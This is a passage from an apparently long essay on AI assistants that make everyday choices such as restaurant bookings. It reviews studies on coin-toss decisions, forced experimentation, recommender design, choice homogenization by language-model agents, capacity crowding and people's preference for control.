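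Filtering is also least reliable for some of the people who need it most. Overload is more likely when people don't know what they want, and an assistant will often struggle to estimate their preferences because their past choices and stated wishes provide little information. A short list based on poor estimates could leave out a restaurant they would have loved.

In the experiments with pencils and MP3 players, longer lists caused trouble only when each option came with many details. So an assistant could show an uncertain user a fairly long list with just the cuisine and price of each restaurant, and show the other details when the user taps on one. For a user in a hurry, it could show two or three restaurants of different kinds and keep the full list one tap away.

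## Whether chance leads people to better options

A short list based on poor estimates can leave out a restaurant the user would have loved, and perhaps no one will notice. Chance can correct such mistakes by sending people to options that neither they nor their assistant would have picked. Researchers have studied people who used a coin toss to settle a hard decision, commuters whose usual stations closed, and consumers who came across products by luck. An economist has also modelled how a recommender's errors affect people's tastes.

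### Twenty thousand coin tosses

*Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2020) describes an experiment on people who were struggling to make a decision. In January 2013, Levitt opened a website where visitors picked a question, such as whether to quit their job or get a tattoo, and tossed a virtual coin. Heads usually meant making the change within two months, and tails meant making no change for at least that long. In about a year, people made 22,511 usable tosses, including 2,186 about quitting a job and 1,686 about ending a relationship. They received surveys two and six months later.

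After two months, 63% of those who replied had followed the coin, compared with the 50% expected if the coin had made no difference. For decisions that independent raters considered important, 56% had followed the coin.

People who quit their jobs differ in many ways from people who stay, so comparing the two groups' happiness wouldn't show what quitting does. But only luck separates people who got heads from people who got tails. Levitt therefore used this formula:

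effect of changing = (happiness after heads − happiness after tails) / (share who changed after heads − share who changed after tails)

Six months after tossing a coin for an important decision, people who got heads were about 0.24 points happier on a scale from 1 to 10 than those who got tails, and 11.2 percentage points more likely to have made the change. Dividing 0.24 by 0.112 gives an estimated benefit of 2.15 points for those whose decision depended on the coin.

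| Six months after the toss | Important decisions | Less important decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Extra chance of changing after heads | 11 points | 30 points |
| Estimated effect of changing on happiness | +2.15 | −0.08 |
| 95% margin of error | 0.9 to 3.4 | −0.5 to 0.3 |

Two points is a large effect, about twice the gap in happiness between everyone who made an important change and everyone who didn't. Because so few people let the coin decide an important matter, the formula also multiplies small errors by about nine. If tails made people 0.1 points less happy for some other reason, such as resentment at being told to stay put, that would add 0.9 points to the estimate. The estimate for quitting a job is 5.2 points, with an error range from less than one point to nearly ten.

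The participants were also unusual. Most learned of the site through the Freakonomics podcast and blog, which Levitt helped to create, and they tended to be young, male and well educated. They had chosen to visit a website that offered to make decisions by coin toss, so they were probably much more willing than most people to follow the result.

Many people also dropped out. The six-month result for important decisions is based on 2,874 replies, partly because the study ended before thousands of participants were due a second survey. About 30% of participants had named a friend who could report on them, and in the working-paper version, *Heads or Tails* (2016), Levitt used these reports to check for bias. For important decisions, 86% of people whose friends said they had followed the coin completed the two-month survey, compared with 80% of those who hadn't. This difference could account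 for about a fifth of the coin's apparent influence on what people did. The friends' reports showed no sign of a worse problem, which would be happy people replying more often after heads and unhappy people replying more often after tails.

Levitt concludes that people may be too cautious about major changes. People who are truly undecided should do about equally well either way, so if those who made a change because of the coin toss ended up happier, they had probably been putting off a good decision.

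If that is right, flipping a coin was a rather poor way to advise people. Among 1,000 people like these, all undecided about something important, a coin would give heads to 500 and cause about 56 extra changes. Advising all 1,000 to change would cause about 112, and produce twice the benefit, if they followed advice as readily as they followed the coin. They might not. Levitt suggests that some people let a coin decide to avoid regretting their own choice, and advice may not give them the same relief. The experiment didn't compare advice with a coin flip.

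For less important decisions, such as dyeing one's hair or joining a gym, making a change had no clear effect on happiness, though people who changed were more likely to think they had decided correctly. Choosing Friday dinner is more like these decisions than like quitting a job.

### A strike on the London Underground

The second study followed people who didn't choose to experiment. On 5 and 6 February 2014, a strike closed 171 of the London Underground's 270 stations for at least part of the time. In *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation* (2015), Larcom, Rauch and Willems used travel-card records to check whether commuters returned to their old journeys afterwards. They selected 18,113 people who travelled every normal weekday morning between 19 January and 15 February, and on at least one day of the strike.

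Before the strike, one of these commuters always travelled from Richmond to St James's Park. The strike closed both stations, so the commuter went from North Sheen to Waterloo instead, found this route quicker and more predictable, and kept using it after the closed stations reopened.

To count such people, Larcom and colleagues took commuters who had made exactly the same journey every morning before the strike. They then checked who was making a different one on the last working day in the records. Some people change their journeys anyway, so what matters is how much more often people switched if the strike had disrupted their travel:

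| Who counts as having had to experiment | Extra share who switched |
|---|---|
| People who left their usual journey during the strike | 5.4 points |
| People whose usual first or last station closed | 2.6 points |
| People whose journey took at least 20% more or less time | 1.2 points |

Larcom and colleagues prefer the first figure, about one commuter in 20. The second misses people who had to find a new route because a station in the middle of their journey closed. But the first may be too high, because people who left their usual journey may already have been more willing to try new routes. A closed station is better evidence that someone had no choice, so the true share may be closer to one in 40.

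The commuters apparently lacked information. Switching was more common in areas where the Underground map, which is not drawn to scale, distorts distances. Covent Garden and Leicester Square are only 260 metres apart, yet many people pay to ride between them.

But people can lack information without having searched too little. If finding a better route takes a lot of trouble, staying on the old one may be sensible. Larcom and colleagues therefore worked out how much trouble a trial would have to involve:

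1. Commuters who left their usual journey during the strike later saved about 20 seconds per trip on average, or 40 seconds a day. This average includes the majority who went back to their old route.
2. Earlier research on wellbeing suggests that cutting 44 minutes from a daily commute is worth about 35% of a month's income. At that rate, saving 40 seconds a day for four years is worth about £380 today.
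3. A person who searches optimally keeps trying new routes as long as the expected gain exceeds the cost of a trial.
4. If these commuters had been searching optimally, then, one day on a new route would have had to seem as bad to them as losing more than £380.

Hardly anyone dislikes an unfamiliar train that much, so Larcom and colleagues conclude that commuters experiment too little.

The £380 estimate is probably too high. The saving adds up to less than 12 hours over four years, so the calculation values an hour at more than £30. At the average Londoner's take-home pay, roughly £13 an hour, the saving would be worth about £150. The records also end eight days after the stations reopened, so nobody knows whether the new habits lasted four years. But even £150 is a lot to give up to avoid one unfamiliar journey, so the conclusion probably still holds.

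By the same figures, the strike was worthwhile for the commuters who had to experiment. They lost about four and a half minutes per trip, or 18 minutes over two days, and would recover that time in 27 working days. This calculation leaves out people who couldn't get to work at all.

The strike wasn't a lottery, and a good journey planner could have done anything useful that its randomness did. But Larcom and colleagues point out that many of these commuters had probably used online planners already. A planner helps only people who check it for a particular journey, and someone who has made the same trip for years has no reason to check.

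### When an accurate recommender goes stale

Journey times are easy to look up, but tastes aren't, and they can change with experience. The economist and novelist Samsun Knight has modelled what happens when a recommender controls most of what people encounter. The model appeared in the *Journal of Cultural Economics* in 2026, and Knight, in *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job*, summarizes it for a general audience. It works like this:

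1. People's liking for a style rises as they get used to it, peaks, and falls as they tire of it. A rest restores their liking.
2. The recommender sees only engagement, such as how long people listen. Low engagement could mean that the music is bad or that it is still unfamiliar.
3. One version of the recommender assumes that engagement measures quality. When people ignore an unfamiliar style, it concludes that the style is bad and recommends it less.
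4. People then never get used to that style, so their engagement stays low and the recommender's prediction keeps coming true. Eventually it stops trying new things altogether.
5. It keeps recommending the familiar styles until people are bored with them.

The Friday dinners can show how a recommender like this could be accurate and still do badly. Suppose the user's enjoyment depends on how often they have eaten a restaurant's food lately:

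| Restaurant | Unfamiliar | Familiar | Overused |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Not applicable | 90 | 70 |
| E | 60 | 95 | 75 |

The user has eaten at restaurant A so often that it now scores 70, and restaurant E would score 60 on a first visit. The assistant books A every week and correctly predicts a score of 70 each time. But if it alternated between the two until the user knew E's food, and if a week's break kept the user from tiring of either, dinners would average 92.5. The assistant couldn't learn this from more dinners at A, however many it booked.

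Knight also considers a recommender that accounts for how tastes develop, but only over the next few months. In the earlier example where E's cooking is an acquired taste, a weekly visitor needs four visits to get used to the food and doesn't come out ahead until the 17th week, so E would fail a three-month test. Platforms typically test changes for weeks or months, but Knight thinks people can take years to learn to like a genre. Hip-hop started at parties in the Bronx in 1973 and took decades to become America's top-selling music. Knight suspects a modern recommender would have dropped it after a few weeks.

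In both versions, moderate errors in the recommender's predictions improve people's enjoyment in the long run. If the assistant's estimates for A and E each have a random error of about seven points, it will rate E above A roughly one Friday in six, and the user will probably make the four visits to E they need within about six months. The errors also give the user a rest from A. Much larger errors would do harm, because the assistant would book D, or somewhere worse, almost as often as A.

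These results are theoretical. According to Dolan, Knight proved them mathematically and checked them with 1,000 simulated trials, with no human participants. Psychologists have found that people like things more after some exposure and less after too much, but Knight's results also depend on how quickly tastes change and how far ahead recommenders look. Knight's real-life examples are only suggestive. For instance, 2025 was the first year since 2011 in which no superhero film earned over $700 million, but this could have many explanations besides overexposure.

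A recent experiment on 8.5 million Netflix users suggests otherwise, at least in the short run. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) reports that better recommendations raised engagement and moved viewing from a few hits towards moderately popular titles. The researchers' explanation is that a better recommender learns more from limited data about each viewer, so it relies less on what is popular with everyone. The experiment shows that more accurate recommendations needn't push everyone towards the same hits, but it doesn't refute Knight, since people can watch less popular titles and still tire of the same genre over several years.

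Even within the model, the errors help only because the recommender has a fault. Knight advises platforms to judge results over longer periods, track how familiar each person is with a style, and explore more than seems worthwhile. A recommender that did the first two well would need random errors much less, since it could rest A and introduce E on purpose. This fits the Google trial described earlier, in which directed exploration improved enjoyment but extra randomness did not.

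### Whether luck itself makes things more enjoyable

So far, this section has covered chance only as a way to find better options. Marketing researchers have also studied whether people enjoy something more because they came across it by chance.

Kim, Affonso and colleagues (2021), in *Serendipity*, treat serendipity as a set of feelings people have when an experience is good, unexpected and partly due to chance. In experiments with subscription services, museums, films, food and music, these feelings made the experience more satisfying, enjoyable and meaningful, and made people willing to pay more for it. Choosing something deliberately tends to remove these feelings, so people can sometimes enjoy a chance encounter more than something they chose themselves.

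TherapyToronto.ca's *Study examines role of serendipity in consumer satisfaction* describes an experiment with a service that recommends music for concentration. Researchers taught about half the participants which features of a song help people focus. For these participants, coming across a song by chance no longer made it more enjoyable. Learning about songs doesn't make a randomly chosen song any worse, so the benefit of chance seems to have come from how people thought about the encounter rather than from better songs. People who believe they know how to choose well may see a random pick as a waste of that knowledge.

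Kim and colleagues also found that the effect was stronger when the encounter was more random, which is hard to explain by quality alone. The effect was weaker when the encounter was unpleasant.

These are the only results here that give an assistant a reason to use chance even if its estimates are perfect. An equal draw among A, B and C lowers expected enjoyment by two points, so the feeling of luck would have to add more than that. But the user already knows all three restaurants and would expect one of them, so the draw might not feel serendipitous. E would be a surprise, but its expected score in the earlier exploration example was 23 points below A's. Someone who eats out every Friday may also know a lot about restaurants, as the trained listeners did about songs, and weekly surprises may stop being surprising.

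The feeling also depends on whether people believe an option came up by chance. A carefully chosen restaurant could please someone as much as a randomly picked one if they thought it was random, but an assistant that hid its selection to get this effect would be deceiving its user.

Researchers could study the pleasure without deceiving anyone by adapting the earlier test of how an assistant describes its choices. Whenever a real draw among A, B and C picked A, the assistant could tell half the users that it had drawn lots and the other half that A had the highest score. Repeating this for a year would show whether the pleasure wears off.

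### What an assistant should learn from a habit

The Richmond commuter had never tried the better route before the strike. An assistant that had studied the commuter's earlier records would have found the same journey every morning and inferred a strong preference for it. Repeating a choice shows at most that someone prefers it to the alternatives they know about. It may not show even that, since people also stick with things they have been meaning to change. An assistant that automates such a habit could make it last longer, because the user no longer has to think about it.

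When the facts are available, the assistant can correct this by calculating that North Sheen to Waterloo is quicker and telling the commuter without being asked. That would be better than a random route, which could easily be slower, and much better than a strike.

Tastes are harder, because the assistant can't calculate whether the user will come to like E. One visit isn't a fair test of an acquired taste, so the assistant could propose four visits over a few months and explain why the first might disappoint. If the user agrees, it should wait until the fourth before using E's score to judge the user's taste. It could also skip A occasionally, before the user gets bored with it. None of this requires chance, but the assistant must record how often the user has had something as well as how much they liked it.

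Some habits also make it hard to tell what the user likes. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* models people who learn their tastes from things they consume in combination. If a user always goes to restaurant A with the same two friends, neither the user nor the assistant can tell how much of the enjoyment comes from the food and how much from the company. They would learn more if the user tried another restaurant with the same friends than if the restaurant and the company both changed at once.

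Assistants should be more restrained about major decisions. Levitt's results are averages for people who were already undecided and willing to consult a coin, so they don't justify an assistant telling people to leave their partners. The toss also gave people a two-month deadline, and the result of the toss didn't influence changes they made after that. An assistant could offer to set a similar deadline and mention that people who hesitate over a big change may be too cautious.

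The best remaining case for real randomness is that developers can't be sure their assistant is as far-sighted as they think. In Knight's model, the faulty recommender's predictions are accurate, so checking them against the results of its own recommendations wouldn't reveal the fault. A developer could instead choose a small group of volunteers at random, have the assistant suggest unfamiliar restaurants to them more often for a year, and compare their enjoyment with everyone else's. If the volunteers ended up happier, the assistant had been exploring too little, and the developer could correct it for all users.

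## What AI agents do to the variety of choices

When a developer changes how its assistant explores, the change can reach every user at once, as can any tendency the assistant already has. A few companies' language models power most of the popular assistants. The worry is choice homogenization, in which choices become less varied, either across people or for one person over time. An assistant can cause one type while reducing the other.

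Suppose Maya and Tom each eat out on four Fridays:

| | Maya's dinners | Tom's dinners |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing for themselves | Italian, Thai, Italian, Greek | Indian, Greek, Indian, Thai |
| Generic assistant | Italian, Thai, Greek, Indian | Italian, Thai, Greek, Indian |
| Personalized assistant | Italian every week | Indian every week |

The generic assistant has no information about its users, so it gives both Maya and Tom the city's four most popular cuisines. Each eats a wider range than before, but they both eat the same things. The personalized assistant books each person's favourite every week, so each has a narrower diet than before and they have less in common.

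### Podcasts on Spotify

Recommendation systems were having the second effect before people delegated choices to language models. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, by Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, describes a two-week experiment in 2019 on 852,937 Spotify subscribers who had never played a podcast in the app. One group saw the ten most popular podcasts among people of their age, sex and country, while the other saw ten that software picked based on their music history.

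The personalized suggestions raised the number of podcasts played per user by 29%. Among people who played at least one, each person's listening was about 11.5% less varied across categories such as comedy and true crime. But listeners differed from one another about 6% more.

The personalized suggestions also attracted people who otherwise wouldn't have listened, which could have distorted the comparison. Holtz and colleagues therefore estimated the effect on people who would have listened either way, and found almost the same loss of variety. The effects faded quickly once the experiment ended, so two weeks of personalized suggestions don't seem to have changed listeners' tastes for long.

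Other experiments have had mixed results. Holtz and colleagues cite one on a news site that also found less variety in what each person read, and one by Dokyun Lee and Kartik Hosanagar in which a recommender left the variety of each person's choices unchanged or slightly higher but made different people's choices more alike. The result probably depends on what the recommender replaces. Spotify's comparison group was getting popular podcasts, so personalization could easily make listeners' choices less alike.

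### Letting a language model choose

*The Basic B**** Effect* (Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when a language model makes the choice itself. The title alludes to the journalist Kashmir Hill, who let AI make everyday decisions for her and felt that it wanted to "turn me into a Basic B."

The first study used old data from 1,000 American Facebook users, with 110 pages that each user followed, or 110,000 choices in all. It worked like this:

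1. For each user, the researchers set aside ten pages as background information and sorted the other 100 into 50 random pairs.
2. They asked the model GPT-4o which page in each pair the user should follow next. The generic agent got no information about the user.
3. The personalized agent got the user's age, gender, ten background pages and a 20-line summary of their status updates.
4. For the human baseline, the researchers picked one page from each pair at random.

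They measured distinctiveness by the popularity of the chosen pages, with less popular pages counting as more distinctive. Eminem's page had 12,353 followers in the data and Edith Piaf's had 69. They measured diversity in two ways. Topical diversity is how evenly the choices are spread over categories such as music and sport:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + pₖ log pₖ) / log k

Here pᵢ is the share of choices in category i, and k is the number of categories. With two categories, Italian and Thai, ten dinners split evenly score 1, nine Italian dinners and one Thai score 0.47, and ten Italian dinners score 0. Psychological diversity is how much the followers' personalities differ from one chosen page to another.

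In the second study, 348 people each chose 10 to 15 items from each of three catalogues, which listed 150 films, 150 books and 150 podcasts, making 12,097 choices in total. GPT-5-mini, a newer model, then chose the same number of items for each person. Its personalized version used a 20-line summary of the person's ChatGPT history. Psychological diversity here meant how much the descriptions of the chosen items differed in meaning.

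The table shows how far the agents' choices were from the human baseline, in standard deviations:

| | Generic agent | Personalized agent |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook pages: distinctiveness | −0.21 | −0.08 |
| Facebook pages: topical diversity | −0.21 | −0.31 |
| Facebook pages: psychological diversity | +0.12 | −0.09 |
| Films, books and podcasts: distinctiveness | −2.20 | +0.74 |
| Films, books and podcasts: topical diversity | +0.29 | −0.02, not significant |
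| Films, books and podcasts: psychological diversity | +0.29 | −0.18 |

Generic agents pulled people towards popular options, and personalized agents mostly narrowed each person's range of choices. The Facebook effects are small. If scores follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.21 means that a randomly chosen human set would be more distinctive than a randomly chosen agent's set about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. The gap of 2.20 in the second study is very large, corresponding to about 94%.

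The human baseline in the Facebook study is its weakest part. Users already followed both pages in every pair, and nobody asked them which they preferred. If asked, they might also have leaned towards popular pages or a favourite topic. So the study shows that agents' picks differ from random ones, but not whether they differ from the users' own. The researchers also dropped 16% of the pairs because an agent failed to name one of the two pages, and most of these failures came from the generic agent.

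The second study used real human choices, so it is better evidence, but it only partly supports the paper's title. Its personalized agents chose more unusual items than people did. One possible reason is that the agents received a description of every item, while people scrolling through 150 titles may have looked for ones they recognized. The catalogues also deliberately included many obscure titles, so an agent that ignored fame would often pick one. A personalized assistant might therefore help little-known films and authors, even if it gives each viewer a narrower selection.

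Neither study measured whether people would have enjoyed the agents' choices. Popular films may be popular because most people like them. Someone with a narrow diet may be happy with it, unless they tire of it or would have come to like something else, as in Knight's model. Both studies also used OpenAI models that are now old, and other models may behave differently.

### Choosing one item at a time

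Matz and colleagues also had some agents choose all their items at once and others choose them one by one. Some personalized agents saw the films, books or podcasts that the person had picked, and had to choose from what was left.

When these better-informed agents chose everything at once, their topical diversity was almost the same as people's own. When they chose one item at a time, it was about 1.6 standard deviations lower. Each pick was added to the list of past choices that the agent saw before the next pick, so a slight lean towards thrillers could lead it to choose almost nothing else. Matz and colleagues say that choosing one by one also made selections less distinctive, but their figures are mixed, and agents that saw only people's actual picks made more distinctive selections this way.

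An assistant that books dinner every Friday chooses one restaurant at a time, and each booking goes into the history it uses for the next. It might avoid some of the narrowing in its choices by planning a month of dinners at once. This requires no randomness, and the user could still change any of the dinners.

People who made unusual or varied choices were also generally no more likely to get such choices from their agents. The main exception was agents that saw the person's actual picks, especially when the agents chose everything at once. A short summary of someone's chats apparently leaves out how adventurous they are.

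The human participants' results provide some evidence for leaving the final choice to the user. Some participants saw the catalogue in random order, some in an order that a language model predicted would appeal to most people, and others in an order tailored to them. The order made almost no difference to how unusual or varied their selections were. But every item remained available, and people had to choose at least ten, so they had reason to look around. Someone who wants one film for tonight might take the first suggestion.

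### A few products and famous brands

People often ask for "a good stapler" without saying anything about themselves, so the assistant is in the same position as Matz's generic agent. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop to see what agents buy in this situation. They showed three models eight real Amazon listings in each of several categories, shuffled the listings' positions, and told the models to buy something suitable for a typical person.

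In some categories, the agents mostly bought a few products and never bought some brands. The favourites differed between models. Claude Sonnet 4 bought one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash bought it about 25% of the time. An update to Gemini shifted its purchases from some products to others, although the products hadn't changed. The experiment had no human shoppers, so it can't show that agents concentrate their purchases more than people do.

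A product's position on the page also strongly affected whether the models bought it. Claude was about five times as likely to buy the same product from the middle of the top row as from the bottom right corner. Telling the models to ignore position did little to reduce the effect. Shuffling the page would therefore make an agent's purchases more varied, but only because the same bias would favor different products each time.

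Concentration also appeared in simulated markets for expert services, where customers can't easily judge what they need. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) reports that when AI agents replaced the buyers and sellers, a single seller attracted the vast majority of customers.

*Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues, 2026) put 207 questions on each of ten topics to three models in March 2025. The questions came from different kinds of consumer, such as bargain hunters and people who care about the environment. On average, the brand or place each model suggested most often appeared in 70 to 76% of its top-five lists. For smartphones, Samsung appeared in at least 91% of each model's lists. Weekend destinations varied much more, with each model's most common city appearing in only 28 to 51% of its lists. A famous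 brand can deserve a place among five suggestions, so these figures are weaker evidence of concentration than results from a test in which the model must choose one.

Żatuchin (2026), in *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?*, asked three newer systems 250 questions about products and services in February and again in September 2026. All three systems named the same brand most often on 57% of the questions in February and 61% in September. Nearly the same brands did well in both months. So a person who switched to a rival's assistant would often get the same suggestion.

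*Incumbent Advantage* (Chu and Hou, 2026) suggests that a famous name matters most when products are otherwise identical. Chu and Hou showed three models ten skincare products with the same prices, ratings and descriptions. One had a well-known brand name and the other nine had invented names. The models recommended the well-known brand in all 670 trials. That could be reasonable, since an established brand may be less risky. But in head-to-head comparisons, Chu and Hou estimate that the models would choose an invented brand half the time if its rating were 0.075 stars higher.

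Brand names mattered mainly as tiebreakers between nearly equal products, where a lottery would be a suitable way to choose. If models pick the same famous brand in every near-tie, an equally good newcomer may never make a sale.

### Answers that change from one request to the next

Not every study finds agents consistent. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) put 117 real shopping questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews, three times each. The recommended products often changed between repeats. On 27 to 40% of the questions, depending on the service, the three answers also differed in whether they called any product the best. ChatGPT expressed a personal preference, such as "my pick", in 79% of the answers that recommended products. A user who asks once could easily mistake one of several possible answers for a settled judgement.

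This doesn't contradict the evidence of concentration. Suppose an assistant names restaurant A 70% of the time, B 20% and C 10%. Someone who asks twice will get two different answers 46% of the time, yet 700 of every 1,000 users will go to A. Switching from one Samsung phone to another also counts as choosing a different product, even though the brand is the same.

Inconsistency does spread customers out a little, but not according to how many each business can serve.

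### One hundred diners and sixty seats

Algorithmic monoculture is the reliance of many decision-makers on the same or very similar algorithms. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that it can leave people worse off even if the shared algorithm is better than any alternative available to them, because everyone makes the same mistakes. A simpler problem arises even if the algorithm makes no mistakes. The same restaurant may be the best choice for each diner, but it can't seat them all.

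Suppose 100 people each ask an assistant for a place to eat tonight. Restaurant A has 60 seats, restaurant B has 40, and every assistant scores A at 90 and B at 88.

| How the assistants choose | Diners who arrive and find no seat, on average |
|---|---|
| All choose A | 40 |
| Each samples from a model that names A 88% of the time | 28 |
| Each draws with equal odds | 10 |
| Each draws with odds of 60 to 40 | 4 |
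| One service assigns 60 diners to A and 40 to B | 0 |

The 88% in the second row comes from applying the training formula in the first section to a choice between A and B, with a weak drift penalty. The 60:40 draw still leaves about four people without a seat because the numbers vary by chance, so 64 might go to A one night and 57 the next. If both restaurants had 10% more seats, fewer than one diner a night would miss out on average. With 10,000 diners and 10,000 seats in the same proportions, about 39 would miss out, or 0.4% instead of 4%.

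Better reasoning alone can't solve the problem. Each assistant could predict that A will be full and choose B instead, but if all 100 reason the same way from the same information, they will all choose B, and 60 users won't get a seat. Separate random draws avoid this, and each user gives up at most two points for a much better chance of getting dinner.

Showing the assistants how many seats are left is often an even better solution. If they book through a system that updates immediately, the first 60 get A and the rest see that it is full. Random draws are more useful for places that don't take bookings, such as beaches, car parks and busy cafés, or when many assistants act before the information can update.

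### Fifty companies and twenty hauliers

Freight companies face a version of the restaurant problem. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) simulated it with language models. Every day for 30 days, each of 50 agents had to find a haulier to carry a load. The 20 hauliers had limited capacity and raised their prices when demand exceeded it. Each agent listed three choices, and its load went to the first haulier on its list with room.

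In the basic version, the most popular haulier got between 14 and 37 of the 50 first choices on the first day, depending on the run. Given the same set of hauliers, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all chose the same one most often. The three most popular hauliers together received 79% of first choices on average.

Much of this concentration then disappeared. Popular hauliers filled up and became expensive, so agents tried others, including newcomers with no reviews. By the end of the month, the top three's share had fallen to about 46%, compared with 18% if the agents had chosen at random. But the companies sending the loads were paying about 80% more than at the start.

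Ezaki and colleagues tried several remedies:

| Change to the market | Top three's share at the end |
|---|---|
| No change | 46% |
| Use a mix of three companies' models | 41%, not a significant difference |
| Show each haulier's remaining capacity | 29% |

Showing capacity also doubled the average benefit to the companies sending loads, because fewer loads went undelivered and prices stayed lower. Keeping the list in a fixed order, instead of shuffling it for each agent, had no clear effect, and neither did showing how popular each haulier was.

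Chance did help when each agent saw a random selection of ten or fewer hauliers instead of all 20. OpenAI's agents then ended the month with a top-three share of 26 to 31%, and the companies they acted for were better off. Agents can't all pick the same haulier if many of them don't see it. A restaurant app could similarly show each assistant a different random part of its directory, but a user might then miss a place they would have loved.

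This was a simulation with invented hauliers, and their reliability didn't affect whether loads arrived. Diners also have more varied tastes than companies looking for a cheap and reliable lorry, so they would probably spread out more anyway. The capacity result is likely to apply more widely, because it depends mainly on agents avoiding places they can see are full.

### Whether models can differ on purpose

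Reusens and colleagues suggest that agents' demand could become more varied if people used different models, raised the temperature setting, or gave their agents personal profiles. Another possibility is to tell an agent that it will do better by choosing differently from the others.

Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, tested this with 16 models and 301 people. They asked 12 open questions, such as "name a city" or "name a colour". One group only had to give a valid answer. A second group would earn a reward for giving the same answer as a partner, and a third for giving a different one. The table shows how often two people, or two copies of the same model, gave the same answer:

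| Instruction | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% |
| Match your partner | 31% | 72% |
| Differ from your partner | 4% | 27% |

The models responded to the incentive, but they still clashed about seven times as often as people. Two people picking at random from n answers would clash once in n tries, on average. By that standard, the models chose as if they had fewer than four answers, and people as if they had nearly 30.

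The models often understood the task, and their written reasoning discussed avoiding obvious answers and choosing obscure ones. But copies of the same model tend to produce the same obscure answers. o4-mini gave a wider range of answers than people did, yet two copies still gave the same answer 14% of the time because the model strongly favoured some answers.

Using different models helped more here than in the freight market. When two different models had to pick different cities, they picked the same one only 9% of the time. This is probably because the choice of a city is arbitrary, so different models tend to pick different cities, while they all tend to pick a cheap and reliable haulier. Mixing models may therefore spread diners among restaurants that are about equally good, but not if one is clearly better.

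Raising the temperature also reduced clashes, but even at extreme settings the models did worse than people. Asking a model to write a long list of answers and then pick one at random helped too. Ballestero and colleagues cite earlier work by Katherine Van Koevering and Kleinberg showing that language models have difficulty randomizing. In their own tests without these aids, one Claude model that only had to give a valid answer gave fewer than two different answers per question on average in 50 attempts, while 50 people gave about 32.

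Ballestero and colleagues collected their data in November 2025, and newer models may do better. Models that reason at length before answering were already better at avoiding each other's choices. An assistant that uses a random number generator, as in a fair lottery, doesn't need this skill. The developer would have to base the odds on the number of seats, since in the restaurant example even a perfectly equal draw leaves ten diners without a seat.

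The draw can also leave out diners with a strong preference. Suppose 30 of the 100 diners strongly prefer A and the other 70 don't mind. The service can give the first group seats at A and have the others draw between A's remaining 30 seats and B's 40. On average, about three people would then miss out.

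## Whether people want chance in their choices, and who may add it

The 70 diners who don't mind where they eat lose little when a service assigns them a restaurant at random. They might still object that nobody asked them, or that a machine left their evening to chance. Economists have measured how much people will give up to make their own choices, and psychologists have tested when people will accept a coin toss.

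### What people pay to choose for themselves

Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, had participants choose between two bets. One paid $20 if they answered a quiz question correctly, and the other paid $20 if a partner answered a different question correctly. Participants had already estimated the chance of each. By those estimates, people who cared only about money would have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time, but participants did so 64.9% of the time. On average, they gave up 8 to 15% of their expected earnings from the bets to rely on themselves.

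People differed a good deal in how much they valued control. According to the working-paper version of Owens, Grossman and Fackler's *The Control Premium* (2012), over 80% of participants bet on themselves unless doing so lowered their expected winnings by more than a fixed amount. That amount was most often zero, but more than a quarter would give up money to keep control, and some would give up money to avoid it.

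In *The intrinsic value of choice*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017) ran an experiment closer to delegating to an assistant, because the advisers were algorithms. Fifty people repeatedly picked one of two shapes, and a correct pick won £10. No shape was better than another, so they were right half the time whatever they did. For each choice, they could then see an algorithm's success rate and fee and decide whether to let it pick for them.

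Delegating was the better choice in half the decisions, but people delegated only 29% of the time. They kept control in 47% of the decisions where delegating was better, and delegated in 5% of those where it was worse. The average person's own guess was worth £5, but an adviser's expected payout after fees had to reach £8.15 before that person was as likely to delegate as not.

Overconfidence explains part of this £3.15 gap. Participants thought they had picked correctly 57% of the time, and allowing for that reduces the gap to £2.50. A dislike of paying fees could explain some of the rest. But Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues conclude that participants knew they were giving up money, because they judged fairly accurately how well they had delegated.

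If diners gave up about the same share of their enjoyment as the quiz players did of their earnings, they would lose 7 to 14 of A's 90 points to choose for themselves. That is more than the gap between A and C, so an assistant that books A could leave some users worse off than if they had picked C themselves. The comparison is loose, because comparing restaurants takes effort and guessing between two shapes doesn't. An experiment in Meemann's *On the economic value of decision rights* also found that how much people value deciding depends on the stakes, the risk and whether they face gains or losses.

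Sometimes people would rather not choose. *Toss and Turn or Toss and Stop?* lists cases from earlier research, including when the options are very similar, when people might regret the decision and when they are choosing for someone else. It also lists choices between unpleasant options, but Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues found that people held on to control just as firmly when trying to avoid losing money.

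*Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* cites a 2016 study in which people would use algorithms that predicted far better than they did only if they could slightly adjust the result. An assistant that books one option but lets the user switch to another with one tap might therefore meet much less resistance than one that doesn't offer the switch.

### Coin tosses for an evening out and for a life

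Keren and Teigen (2010), in *Decisions by coin toss*, asked Dutch students about two people injured in a car crash when only one intensive-care place was free. One was a woman of 69, and the other was a man of 32 who had caused the crash. Some students judged whether the reasons for saving one were stronger. Others had to save one of them or toss a coin. Keren and Teigen repeated this with less serious decisions:

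| Decision | Judged the reasons equally strong | Chose the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Which crash victim gets intensive care | 59% | 17% |
| Which patient gets a kidney | 53% | 26% |
| Whose name goes first on an article | 42% | 30% |
| Whether two friends see a play or a concert | 42% | 52% |

In the two medical cases, significantly fewer people chose the coin than thought the reasons were equal. In the other two, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The decisions were all hypothetical, and the students came from different universities, which may account for some of the variation between rows. Still, the results suggest that people object much less to a coin toss when choosing an evening out than when a life is at stake.

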